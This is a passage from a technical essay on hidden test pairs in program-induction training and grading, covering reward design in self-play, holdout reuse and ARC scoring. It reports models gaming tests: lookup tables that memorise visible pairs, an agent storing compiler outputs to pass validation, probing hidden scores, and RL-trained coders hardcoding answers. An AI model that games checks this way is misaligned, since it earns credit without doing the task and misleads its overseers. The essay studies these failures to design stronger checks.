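Inputs can also be too similar. In the ten-pair task described earlier, which replaces each number in a list and adds up the results, the last two hidden inputs are [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 2, 3, 0, 4]. Any program that ignores the order of the list gives the same output on both. The tenth pair therefore adds a check only for mistakes that involve order. For all other mistakes, the five hidden pairs amount to four tests.

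Varied outputs don't guarantee that the inputs exercise the whole program. Suppose the reference program sorts short lists but reverses any list of more than ten numbers. Ten short lists can produce ten different outputs without reaching the reversal rule, so a solver that always sorts will pass.

The opposite fault occurs when only the hidden inputs reach a branch of the program. Suppose the reference program adds up a list but stops at the first negative number. The five visible lists contain no negative numbers, and one hidden list does. A solver that returns the plain sum matches every visible pair but scores −0.5. A solver that passes such a task either guessed well or got the rule from the message.

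### What the proposer's reward pays for

Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. The solver attempts each task eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The formula is meant to encourage tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible. A task solved in one of eight attempts scores 0.875, the maximum, while a task solved in seven of eight scores 0.125. The score doesn't depend on why an attempt succeeded or failed.

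Suppose the message for the program that stops at the first negative number warns the solver about negative numbers without explaining what the program does with them. The solver might skip them, use their absolute values, return −1 or stop. If one attempt in eight stops, the proposer earns 0.875. It earns the same for a task whose visible pairs show the whole rule clearly, if the rule is so intricate that the solver works it out only once in eight attempts. The formula therefore gives the same reward whether the task trains the solver on a lucky guess or a real inference. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often either kind of task occurred.

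The reward for a single round of eight attempts also depends on chance. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected reward is

E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8.

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second term removes the reward of 1 that the proposer would otherwise get when all eight attempts fail.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | Chance that all eight fail | Expected reward |
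|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.53 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 90% | practically zero | 0.10 |
| 100% | zero | 0 |

The expected reward is highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. If a task's visible pairs fit four equally plausible rules and the solver picks one at random, the expected reward is very close to that maximum. If the task is so vague that a guess is right one time in a hundred, the expected reward is almost zero. So the reward discourages the worst underdetermined tasks, but it favours moderately underdetermined ones as much as tasks of the right difficulty.

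The reward gives the proposer some reason to choose inputs that catch mistakes. Suppose four of the eight attempts pass, two with correct programs and two with wrong ones, so the reward is 0.5. Adding an input that both wrong programs fail would raise it to 0.75. But if every passing program is wrong, catching all of them leaves no successes and reduces the reward to zero.

Another rule discourages unusual inputs. If the reference program crashes on any of the ten inputs, the proposal counts as badly formatted and receives a reward of −1. For a task that would otherwise earn 0.5, an input with a 10% chance of causing a crash lowers the expected reward by 0.15. Empty lists, negative numbers and very large values are among the inputs most likely to expose a partial rule, but also among the most likely to cause a crash. The proposer may therefore learn to avoid them, though nobody has measured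 this in AZR.

A task that the solver always passes, like the divisibility example, gives the proposer no reward. In training this counts against the proposal, because the system compares each reward with the average for proposing tasks of the same type. The solver can still train on the task, however. It trains on new valid tasks in the step that creates them. Zhao and colleagues also add every valid induction task to the buffer, regardless of its reward, and draw on the buffer when a batch has too few new tasks.

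`return False` earns the solver a reward of 1 each time. The system compares that reward with the average over all induction answers, not with other attempts at the same task. If half of those answers pass and the rest are wrong but well formatted, the average is 0.25 and `return False` scores one standard deviation above it. Comparing it only with attempts at the same task would give it no credit, since every attempt passes. This too is an inference from the published formulas.

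### What experiments on the reward have found

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a different proposer reward in AZR, which peaks at 1 when half the attempts succeed and gives only 0.25 for one success in eight. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, though the change might have helped if lucky guesses had been holding AZR back. The experiment doesn't settle whether they were, because the new reward also gives less for hard tasks that are fair, and the results did not separate induction from the other task types.

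They also sampled 800 deduction questions from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder to solve. In deduction, the program and the input determine the answer, so a lower success rate means a harder question. In induction, a lower success rate could also mean that the visible pairs have become less informative, so a rising difficulty curve would be ambiguous unless someone inspected the inputs.

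Whatever its flaws, the proposer's reward seems to have a limited effect on benchmark scores. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer untrained, the overall score of the 7B base model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. This result comes from a single run covering all three task types.

### Asking for diverse inputs

Zhao and colleagues ask the proposer for diverse inputs that cover the whole input space and would let someone deduce the program. A proposer that followed these instructions would include a multiple of 7.

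A prompt can request certain inputs but cannot enforce the request. Training rewards the proposer based on the solver's success rate, and that reward may or may not favour the requested inputs.

In the task with the replaced numbers, the proposer only partly follows the instructions. Its reasoning includes the need for lists with different sets of numbers, and its ten inputs produce seven different outputs, but no list is empty or has more than five numbers.

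Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding diversity. One reward measured how much a proposed program differed from the example programs in the prompt, and another favoured inputs or outputs that had rarely occurred before. Neither made a significant difference. These rewards did not measure whether the inputs within one task could distinguish a right program from a wrong one, so the result is little evidence for or against checks that do.

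### Earlier evidence from synthetic program data

Researchers met a version of this problem before language models began to set their own tasks, when they trained neural synthesizers on millions of random programs with random inputs and tested them on more data from the same generator. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) reproduced the Karel model of Bunel and colleagues. Their reproduction got all six input–output pairs right in 73.52% of the original test tasks. When they kept the same test programs but generated new grids, with sizes, walls and markers spread as evenly as possible, accuracy fell to 27.9%.

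The model did much worse on some kinds of grid, scoring only 0.04% when 85% of the cells held markers, mostly in large piles. A model of the same design, trained on the same programs but with evenly spread inputs, scored 68.99% on those grids. The drop shows that the original model had come to depend on the kind of grid its generator produced. The original hidden grids came from that generator too, so testing on them could not reveal this dependence. The drop does not measure false passes, because both the shown and the hidden grids changed.

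The program generator also left out some kinds of programs. The model scored 99.24% on test programs made up only of actions, such as moving and turning, but 16% on new programs consisting of a single action. Shin and colleagues found that every program in the original data had at least two actions, including at least one move.

On 36 exercises that people had written for students, the original model solved four and the one retrained on evenly spread inputs solved seven. When both models had trained with a varying number of pairs, they solved 12 and 11, respectively. The exercises usually came with fewer than five pairs, so training with fewer pairs helped more than spreading the inputs evenly.

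Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019), in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, chose inputs separately for each program. They worked with DeepCoder, a small language for manipulating lists of integers, and used a constraint solver to find inputs that satisfied certain rules. All the inputs in a set had to be different, as did all the outputs, and no output could be the same as its input. Their most demanding method also tracked what each line of the program did, such as whether it changed the length or maximum of a list, and required each new input to produce a different pattern of changes from all the previous ones.

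Clymo and colleagues report that data from their approach distinguished between programs better than data from earlier methods, and that models trained on it generalised better to unfamiliar data. The rule against repeated outputs suits lists and integers but cannot work for ten yes/no pairs, because there are only two possible outputs.

Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, judged existing corrections for biased data insufficient. They proposed generating the data adversarially and reported better results. A trained proposer resembles this approach, because the solver's failures influence which tasks the proposer sets.

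### How well language models write tests

Most of the recent evidence comes from ordinary programming problems, where the test writer has a description of the task. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) measures how well model-written tests cover and expose faults in wrong programs. In its results by type of fault, Qwen3-32B had the highest overall score, 43.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 36.5. Qwen2.5-7B and its coding variant, the model families AZR's main runs start from, scored 35.0 and 33.7. On programs that failed by giving a wrong answer, the kind of fault that matters most in induction, these two models scored 38.7 and 35.5. The paper also reports a substantial gap between the models and human experts.

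These scores do not directly give the rate of false passes in AZR, whose proposer sees the reference program and writes ten inputs for it. But they suggest that a 7B model often fails to write an input that would expose a mistake. Newer models may do much better, as GPT-5 did when it wrote tests for formal specifications.

A second source of tests can find errors that the first one missed. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* reports that 32 of Claude 3.7's answers, or 9.6% of those that passed the handwritten tests, failed when the researchers added automatically generated ones. This shows that tests written by people can have blind spots too.

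When one model fills both roles, the proposer and the solver may also share a misconception. *Coding Triangle* (2025) asked models to judge whether test cases were correct. QwQ-32B was right on up to 90% of the official cases. When models judged cases they had written, most of their errors were accepting a wrong case. AZR avoids wrong outputs by running the reference program, but this does not supply inputs that the model missed. If a model overlooks century years when solving a task, it may well overlook them when choosing inputs too.

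Other studies mainly concern tests that do not work at all. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that slightly more than half of the tests from plain prompting passed when run. In some cases the models wrote new classes to override the code under test instead of repairing a broken test. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 model-written unit tests and found 72.1% of them usable. The failure rate ranged from 13.4% for GPT-5.4 to 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Among the failures, 15.6% had a wrong expected output, which code coverage tools cannot detect.

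AZR avoids most of these faults because its executor supplies the outputs and the induction proposer cannot change the reference program. These failure rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the proposer's inputs are informative.

### Checks that would reject weak inputs

A training system could enforce some of what the prompt requests. The checks differ in the resources they need and in which weak inputs they catch.

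| Check | Extra work per task | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the pairs at random | Almost none | Visible halves that are weak because of the order of the inputs | Any kind of input absent from all ten pairs |
| Reject constant outputs | Comparing ten outputs | The ten inputs with no multiple of 7 | Tasks with one exceptional pair |
| Require branch coverage | One traced run per input | The missing long lists and the missing "code" string | Rules with no branches, such as `n % 7 == 0` |
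| Add inputs from an independent generator | Writing the generator, then one run per input | Common errors that the proposer overlooked | Rare errors such as the one on "code" |
| Require the hidden pairs to expose wrong programs | Running every wrong program on every hidden input | Every mistake in the collection | Mistakes outside the collection |

A random split cannot make up for having too few useful inputs. If only one of the ten inputs reaches a certain branch, it either lands in the hidden half and tests something the solver never saw, or lands in the visible half, where the solver can handle it by storing the answer. With two such inputs, each half gets one 56% of the time, and with three, each half gets at least one 83% of the time. A system that knows which branch each input reaches can instead put one in each half.

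Rejecting constant outputs would have stopped the divisibility task, but the proposer could satisfy that check by replacing 10 with 7 in the visible half. The program `return n == 7` would then pass all ten pairs. Requiring both true and false outputs in each half prevents this, because the hidden half then needs a multiple of 7 too. If that multiple is 21, the program fails. The stricter rule takes no more compute, but it discards more tasks.

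Shin and colleagues enforced branch coverage when they generated their new grids. If a program crashed on any of the five grids, or if the five together missed a branch, they discarded all five and started again. This can take many attempts when a branch is rarely reached, and it never succeeds if no input can reach the branch, so a self-play system would need a limit on retries. The check is also weak for programs without branches, such as the divisibility program, because a single input gives full coverage.

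Of these checks, only an independent generator lets us put a limit on the error rate, and only if it draws its inputs at random. For the divisibility program, catching `return False` with 95% probability would take 20 random integers. With 100, `return False` would go undetected about once in 5 million tasks.

It is hard to know which inputs are valid. The program that replaces numbers in a list accepts only 0 to 4. If a generator drew lists of three numbers from 0 to 99, the program would run without crashing on only one list in 8,000. The system could instead make small changes to the proposer's own inputs, as EvalPlus does with ChatGPT's, but many of the new inputs would miss the same cases as the originals.

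Shin and colleagues even out a generator's inputs by choosing a feature, such as list length, and keeping each input with a probability that falls as its value of that feature becomes more common. If 80% of the lists are short and 20% are long, the system keeps every long list and a quarter of the short ones. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to choose the features by hand. Few people would think of using the remainder after division by 7, but balancing true and false outputs would have the same effect.

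The system could require the hidden pairs to expose mutants, the slightly altered copies of the reference program described earlier, without relying on branches or a random generator. A mutant that tests divisibility by 6 instead of 7 passes all ten original inputs, because none is a multiple of either number. The system could reject the task until the proposer supplies an input that exposes the mutant, such as 7. Some mutants may be equivalent to the reference, so that no input can expose them, and the system would therefore have to accept a task once the hidden pairs expose most mutants.

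Collecting the solver's earlier wrong answers would take less compute, because AZR already runs the solver eight times on each task. If a failed program gets every visible pair right, those pairs don't rule out every wrong program. When most of a task's failures are like this, the solver was probably guessing. In a task that is hard but fair, more of the failed programs should get a visible pair wrong. Counting the failures that fit every visible pair would help separate these two kinds of task, which both earn 0.875, and the grader already runs all ten pairs. The system would have to filter out lookup tables, since they also fit the visible half and fail the hidden one.

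Comparing the passing programs with the reference program on 100 fresh inputs would also expose many false passes. This would take at most 900 short runs, far less computation than generating eight answers with a language model. None of the AZR experiments described here tested these checks, so how much they would improve training is unknown.

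## What changes when hidden pairs are used for selection or training

A pair can stay hidden from the solver and still influence which program is submitted. Suppose a language model writes 100 programs for the leap-year task from the four visible pairs, and a script runs them all on the hidden pairs and submits one that passes. The single-program bound, under which 60 passes limit the error rate to 5%, doesn't apply here because it requires that the hidden pairs had no influence on which program the grader judges.

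The same problem arises when a developer decides which model to keep. Suppose ten checkpoints of a training run each solve half of all tasks, and their scores on 100 test tasks vary independently. The highest of the ten scores will be about 58% on average.

### The cost of choosing among candidates

A program with an error rate of e or more passes h random pairs with probability at most exp(−eh). With k candidates, the probability that at least one such program passes is at most k · exp(−eh), by the same addition of probabilities as in the bound for visible pairs. Here k counts only the programs that the grader tests, not every program the solver could have written. The probability is at most δ whenever

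h ≥ (ln k + ln(1/δ)) / e.

| Candidates (k) | Hidden pairs needed at e = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 10 | 106 |
| 100 | 153 |
| 1,000 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 337 |

Each tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 46 pairs, so selection is affordable for a grader who plans for it.

Using five hidden pairs to select from many programs can make it almost certain that at least one wrong program passes. A program that errs on 45% of inputs passes five random pairs with probability 0.55^5, or about 5%. If 100 such programs err independently, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If all 100 err on the same inputs, they pass or fail together, and the probability stays at about 5%. Programs sampled from one language model probably fall somewhere in between.

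Testing the chosen program again on pairs that played no part in the choice helps catch a wrong program that was chosen by luck. Singhal and colleagues did this by running each chosen program on 10,000 other inputs. Drawing new pairs for each candidate doesn't help, because 100 wrong programs still get 100 chances to pass by luck.

Selecting on visible pairs is riskier still, because it favours programs that store answers. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a task in which Codex, a coding agent, had to write a C compiler. The agent ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version scored 97% on the validation tests and 0% on the held-out ones. AIDE, which selects programs by their visible validation score, chose it.

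### When each verdict shapes the next attempt

A solver may also submit a program, learn the result and revise the program. Its later programs then depend on the hidden pairs through the earlier results, a situation statisticians call adaptive reuse.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if earlier feedback from the holdout set could have come out in N different ways, the probability of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most N.

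Suppose the grader reports only pass or fail for the whole hidden set, and the solver stops at its first pass. Every result before that pass is a failure. With the solver's random choices fixed, its first 1,000 attempts can therefore involve at most 1,000 different programs, and the 199 pairs from the table are still enough. More feedback allows more possible sequences of results, and each sequence can lead to a different program.

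| Feedback over 1,000 submissions | Programs the solver could submit | Hidden pairs that suffice at e = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 1,000 | 199 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the tenth pass | about 2.7 × 10^23 | 1,139 |
| Pass or fail, no limit on passes | about 2^1000 | 13,923 |
| Number of pairs passed | about (h + 1)^999 | about 248,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and an honest solver would probably do much less damage. The leap-year task shows how a solver could exploit a reported score. It first submits a program that always returns false, then 400 more programs that each return true for a single year. If one of these scores higher than the first program, its year is a hidden leap year. If it scores lower, the year is a hidden common year, and if it scores the same, the year isn't in the hidden set. After 401 submissions, the solver can write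 a lookup table that passes every hidden pair. If the grader reported only pass or fail, all 401 programs would fail on nearly any hidden set of 60 random years, and the solver would learn almost nothing.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack that needs no knowledge of the inputs. A contestant submits random lists of yes/no answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote at each position. The kept lists match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The gain in apparent accuracy grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, a normal approximation gives an apparent accuracy of about 61%. In their experiment, the final list was no better than guessing on 8,000 labels that had not counted towards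 the score.

When a grader shows the failing input and its correct output, as CodeARC's oracle does, the solver can simply store the pair. In its production mode, *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) accordingly turns a hidden test that the agent fails into a visible test for the next version.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for people who want to consult the same hidden data many times. The user has a visible dataset and may ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a program's error rate. Thresholdout calculates that average on both the visible and the hidden data.

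If the averages on the visible and hidden pairs are close, Thresholdout releases the visible average. The contestant could have calculated that number, so they learn only that the two are close. If the averages differ by more than a threshold with random noise added, Thresholdout releases the hidden average, with noise added too, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

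The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer released before then is within a chosen tolerance of the true average, even if each answer influenced the next question. The number of questions can be exponential in the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them exceed the threshold.

In one experiment, the labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst used 10,000 hidden examples to choose 500 variables and then tested the classifier on the same examples. Its reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

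Thresholdout is poorly suited to program induction. Solvers usually submit programs that fit every visible pair, so any program with a high error rate on the hidden pairs uses up some of the budget. In CodeARC, about two in five of o3-mini's programs that fitted the visible pairs were wrong. If all of those wrong programs had error rates above the threshold, a budget of ten would last for about two dozen programs.

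The proof also requires a hidden set of about 1.7 million examples for 1,000 questions, a tolerance of ten percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not intended for direct use, and they chose looser ones for the experiment.

### The Ladder

The Ladder is a leaderboard for competitions in which contestants submit repeatedly. It releases a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A contestant who submits random guesses therefore learns very little from most of them.

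With a margin of one percentage point, the best score on the Ladder can improve only about 100 times, however many programs the contestant submits, which limits the number of possible score histories. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n hidden pairs, the displayed score differs from the true score of the contestant's best submission by an error that grows at most as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n). The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, so a contestant whose program doesn't beat that score never learns how good the program was.

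This guarantee also requires many hidden pairs, more than 40,000 for 1,000 submissions and an error of at most ten points with 95% probability. The theorem assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt also used 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition to test a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed, because the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

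### Fixed pairs and fresh tasks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the hidden pairs determine the reward, which is used to update the model's weights. A single pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information about the hidden outputs, but these bits can add up when the model trains on the same task many times.

A model can earn reward without working out the hidden outputs. If a task has five fixed hidden pairs with yes/no outputs, a program whose fixed answers are no better than random guesses passes with probability 1/32, and at least one of eight such independent programs passes 22% of the time. The reward then makes the model more likely to write the passing program again. When the task comes up again with the same pairs, that program passes again, and training reinforces it further.

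Fresh tasks weaken this leak because a program that passed an earlier task's hidden pairs by chance doesn't help with a different function. AZR creates new tasks at each step, though it also draws old ones from its buffer. New hidden pairs for an old task also help, because a program that passed the old pairs by chance will probably fail some of the new ones. Neither remedy removes regularities that the tasks share. If most hidden outputs are `False` in every task, a model can learn to return `False` by default, even if it never sees the same task twice.

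Other research suggests that training does leave traces of individual tasks. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's answers to prompts used in its reinforcement learning become more alike, while its answers to unseen prompts remain varied. This similarity is a sign of familiarity with the task, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the hidden outputs. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that higher training reward can come with almost no advantage in test accuracy, and warns of overfitting to the reward.

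### Models that learned to list answers

The clearest evidence on rule induction comes from the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, a set of 1,000 tasks at 20 difficulty levels. The next table shows how many answers fitted the original trains but failed after the renaming.

| Model | Such answers, out of 1,000 tasks | Success with a real rule on the hardest 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
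| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

Across all models, 458 of these list answers came from the ten hardest levels and 40 from the ten easiest. Models seem to fall back on lists when they cannot find a rule. But weakness alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o did no better than GPT-5-nano on the hardest tasks and never submitted a list. Olmo 3.1 had the same training setup as Olmo 3 but more reinforcement learning, which suggests that training is a cause. The comparison between GPT models is weaker evidence because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained them.

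Two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO were trained for about 500 steps, each with a different checker. With the weaker checker, the score under the original names and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, the score under the original names kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the stronger checker, the two scores stayed together throughout.

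Neither reward used hidden pairs, since even the stricter checker only renamed examples the model had seen. Renaming exposes an answer that merely lists trains, because the listed names no longer exist, but it cannot catch a wrong rule that fits every visible train, such as "carries a short car" when the right rule is "carries a red car". Hidden trains could catch both mistakes. A grader also cannot rename the inputs in most programming tasks, since replacing 2020 with another year may change the right answer.

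### Training with weak and strong tests

Evidence on test strength comes from ordinary coding tasks, where the solver has a description. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained pairs of models that differed only in the tests used for the reward. One model in each pair had to pass the original tests from the MBPP benchmark, about three per task, and the other had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The main experiment used a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, 250 training tasks, 400 steps and five repetitions.

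The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger set rejected. Zhang examined all of them and judged that about 48% were really wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The other cases had other causes, such as an extra test that rejected correct code.

Yet rewarding wrong programs did little measurable harm. On tasks outside the training set, the models trained with strong tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable gap. The share of rewarded programs that were false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and didn't teach the models new ways to exploit the tests.

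The apparent conflict with the results of Helff and colleagues may come from a difference between the two weaknesses. Listing the trains works on every task, so each reward for it strengthens a habit that also works on the next task. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were specific to their tasks, and a mistake that passes three weak tests on one task is of little use on another. If this explains the difference, a program-induction reward that checks only visible pairs is much more dangerous than one with a few weak hidden pairs, because a lookup table always passes the visible pairs. The experiments also differ in model size and in the kind of task, so this remains a conjecture. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training, and cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false passes sometimes led to collapse.

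Reinforcement learning doesn't always eliminate stored answers in coding tasks. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 programs from its trained model and found 56 that hardcoded the sample pairs and four that returned constant or degenerate guesses. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct algorithm. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), 10% to 14% of the LeetCode programs that passed the visible tests were cheating after reinforcement learning, depending on the model.

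X-Coder's reward was the fraction of tests passed. With this reward, a lookup table that fits five visible pairs and fails five hidden ones would still earn half the reward. DeepCoder, another coding model, earned a reward only when its program passed every sampled test. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this stops the model from printing memorised answers to public tests. None of these experiments, including the one on trains, compares training on rule induction with and without hidden pairs.

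### A second hidden set for the final verdict

The practical solution is to keep two hidden sets. The grader uses one as often as necessary, for rewards or for choosing among candidates, and runs the final program once on the other. If the program passes all sixty random pairs in the final set, its error rate is below 5% at 95% confidence, no matter how many candidates it was selected from.

Kaggle splits its test data in much this way. Contestants see their scores on one part during the competition, and the other part determines the final ranking. The winner's final score may still slightly overestimate its performance on new data, because the winner is chosen from many submissions by that same score.

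A final set also loses value if a failure sends the developer back for another attempt. Five attempts on the same set, with only pass/fail feedback and a stop at the first pass, require 93 pairs instead of 60. Drawing new pairs each time prevents information from leaking between attempts, but a wrong program still gets five chances to pass, so each new set would also need about 93 pairs.

The final test of a trained model has to use whole tasks that played no part in the rewards or the choice of checkpoint. Before the first run, Zhang set aside 128 MBPP tasks and fixed the number of training steps, so nobody could pick the checkpoint that happened to score best on those tasks.

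## Hidden grids and private tasks in the ARC benchmarks

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, holds back both individual outputs and whole tasks. An ARC task is a small induction problem on coloured grids. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid and its output grid, and must produce the output grids for one or more test inputs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the median number of demonstration pairs as three. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. People wrote every task, each with its own rule, and the rules assume only what small children know about objects, counting and simple geometry.

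The solver may offer two grids for each test input, and the input counts as solved if either grid matches the right output in every cell. A task's score is the share of its test inputs that the solver gets right, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, inferred the averaging rule from their own results. The published description defines the score as an average over all test outputs, but every score they received was a multiple of 100/720. Averaging over 120 tasks with one, two or three test inputs each would produce such multiples, because a half or a third of 1/120 is a whole number of 720ths. If the score were an average over outputs, 720 is the only number of outputs between 100 and 799 that would fit their scores.

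This scoring gives partial credit, unlike the strict rule that a program must pass every hidden pair. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 76.11% on 120 public tasks. The system got every test input right in 86 of those tasks, so it would have scored 71.7% under the strict rule.

The hidden output tests a solver's answer to one task, while private tasks, which nobody outside the benchmark's organisers has seen, test the solver as a whole. Keeping these tasks private also stops developers from storing the answers or adjusting their system until it happens to get those tasks right.

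### A hidden output with a visible input

In the grading described so far, the solver is given neither half of a hidden pair. An ARC solver is given the test input and submits a grid instead of a program, so it only needs a rule that works on that one input. If it has several candidate programs, it can run them all on the test grid and discard those that crash. If the rest produce the same grid, the choice between them doesn't affect the answer.

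When candidate answers disagree, the solver has a choice to make. Land's system collects up to 29 candidates per test input from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which receive the task as text, as an image or as a programming problem. Three further runs of GPT-5.2 then compare the candidates and pick two. In one task, the rule stamps a pattern at marked cells, but the demonstrations do not settle what happens when the pattern would run over the edge of the grid. Twelve candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave a different wrong grid, and only one was right. The judging model identified the edge as the only ambiguity and used the two attempts to submit one grid for each reading, one of which was correct.

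Allowing two attempts thus makes the test fairer when the demonstrations are ambiguous, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence that the solver found the rule. The solver above earned full credit without determining what happens at the edge.

### What one large grid catches

A lookup-table program for an ARC task needs a default output for the test grid. Plausible defaults are the unchanged input or a copy of a demonstration output. Both fail in nearly every task because the output must match exactly. Nguyen and Trinh measured the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark, released in 2025. The median input has 361 cells, and about 70% of outputs have the same shape as their input. In those pairs, the rule changes a median of 12.3% of the cells. Returning the input unchanged would get about 88% of the cells right in a typical such pair and still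 score zero.

The protection is weaker when outputs are small. A single-cell output has only ten possible answers, and two attempts can cover two of them. The protection also depends on how carefully the task is designed. Nguyen and Trinh wrote 12 shortcut solvers, including ones that copy the input, repeat a demonstration output or look up colours and shapes in a table. These solved 15.7% of the tasks from one of their early automatic generators.

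Rules that are only partly right are harder to catch with so few tests. Nguyen and Trinh count 172 test inputs in the public evaluation set, or 1.43 per task, while Land counts 167. By Land's count, 75 tasks have one test input, 43 have two and 2 have three. If the test grids were random, a rule that fails on a fifth of all grids would pass every test grid of a randomly chosen task 74% of the time.

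Suppose the right rule recolours the largest object, but a solver recolours the leftmost one. With three objects placed at random, these are the same object a third of the time. The wrong rule therefore fits three demonstrations about once in 27 times, and when it does, it passes the test grid one time in three. A solver that considers hundreds of wrong rules will find some that fit the demonstrations.

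A large grid is a better test when the rule treats each object separately. The median input in the public evaluation set has 12 single-coloured regions, not counting those in its most frequent colour. A rule that mishandles 10% of regions would get all 12 right 28% of the time if its errors were independent. Errors within one grid are probably correlated, so the true figure would be higher. A rule about the whole grid, such as which way to move everything, is still tested only once per grid.

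However, the test grids are not random, and the people who write them often include something new. Land describes a task whose demonstrations show water flowing downwards. The second test input adds walls that block the flow. Most of his system's candidates ignored the walls, and so did the judging model, which discarded the few candidates that handled them. The system solved the first test input but failed the second. If the task had contained only the first, it would have counted as fully solved.

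In 11 of the 45 public tasks with more than one test input, the system solved some of the inputs but not all. These cases don't prove that a single wrong rule passed one grid and failed another, because the system answers each input separately and may have used different rules.

A new element in the test grid works like the year 2100 in the leap-year task, and here too the visible pairs may not determine the right answer. In another of Land's examples, a legend in the grid assigns colours to symbols. The test grid can be read with the legend as before or inverted, and the inverted reading is correct. All eight candidates chose the simpler reading, and the system stopped searching because they agreed. Land calls this difficulty arguably artificial. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, guards against unfair tasks by testing them on people. At least two members of the public solved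 each ARC-AGI-2 task under the same limit of two attempts.

### Programs that fit every demonstration and fail the test

Solvers that write programs let researchers measure directly how often the demonstrations are not enough. Nguyen and Trinh had the language model Qwen3.8-27B answer with a grid and then write its rule as a Python function. They ran the function on every demonstration pair and on the test input. The fine-tuned version in the table was trained further on its own correct solutions.

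| Model | Limit on thinking | Programs requested | Fitted every demonstration | Wrong on the test grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64,000 tokens | 344 | 98 | 22 (22%) |
| Fine-tuned version | 32,000 tokens | 172 | 37 | 10 (27%) |

So roughly one in four fitting programs was wrong. The samples are small, so a 95% interval for the second figure is wide, from about 15% to 43%. Several programs may also belong to the same task, and the fine-tuned model had trained on solutions to some of these tasks.

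Both percentages are lower limits on the share of wrong programs, because a partial rule can pass a single test grid. CodeARC rejected 42% of the programs that fitted ten visible pairs, but it searched for inputs that would make each one fail. The two benchmarks could therefore have similar shares of wrong programs despite their different rejection rates.

Fitting the demonstrations is still useful evidence for a solver that has to choose an answer. When Nguyen and Trinh put the output of a program that fit the demonstrations ahead of the fine-tuned model's own grid, the number of solved inputs rose from 41 to 50 out of 172, and every input the model had already solved stayed solved.

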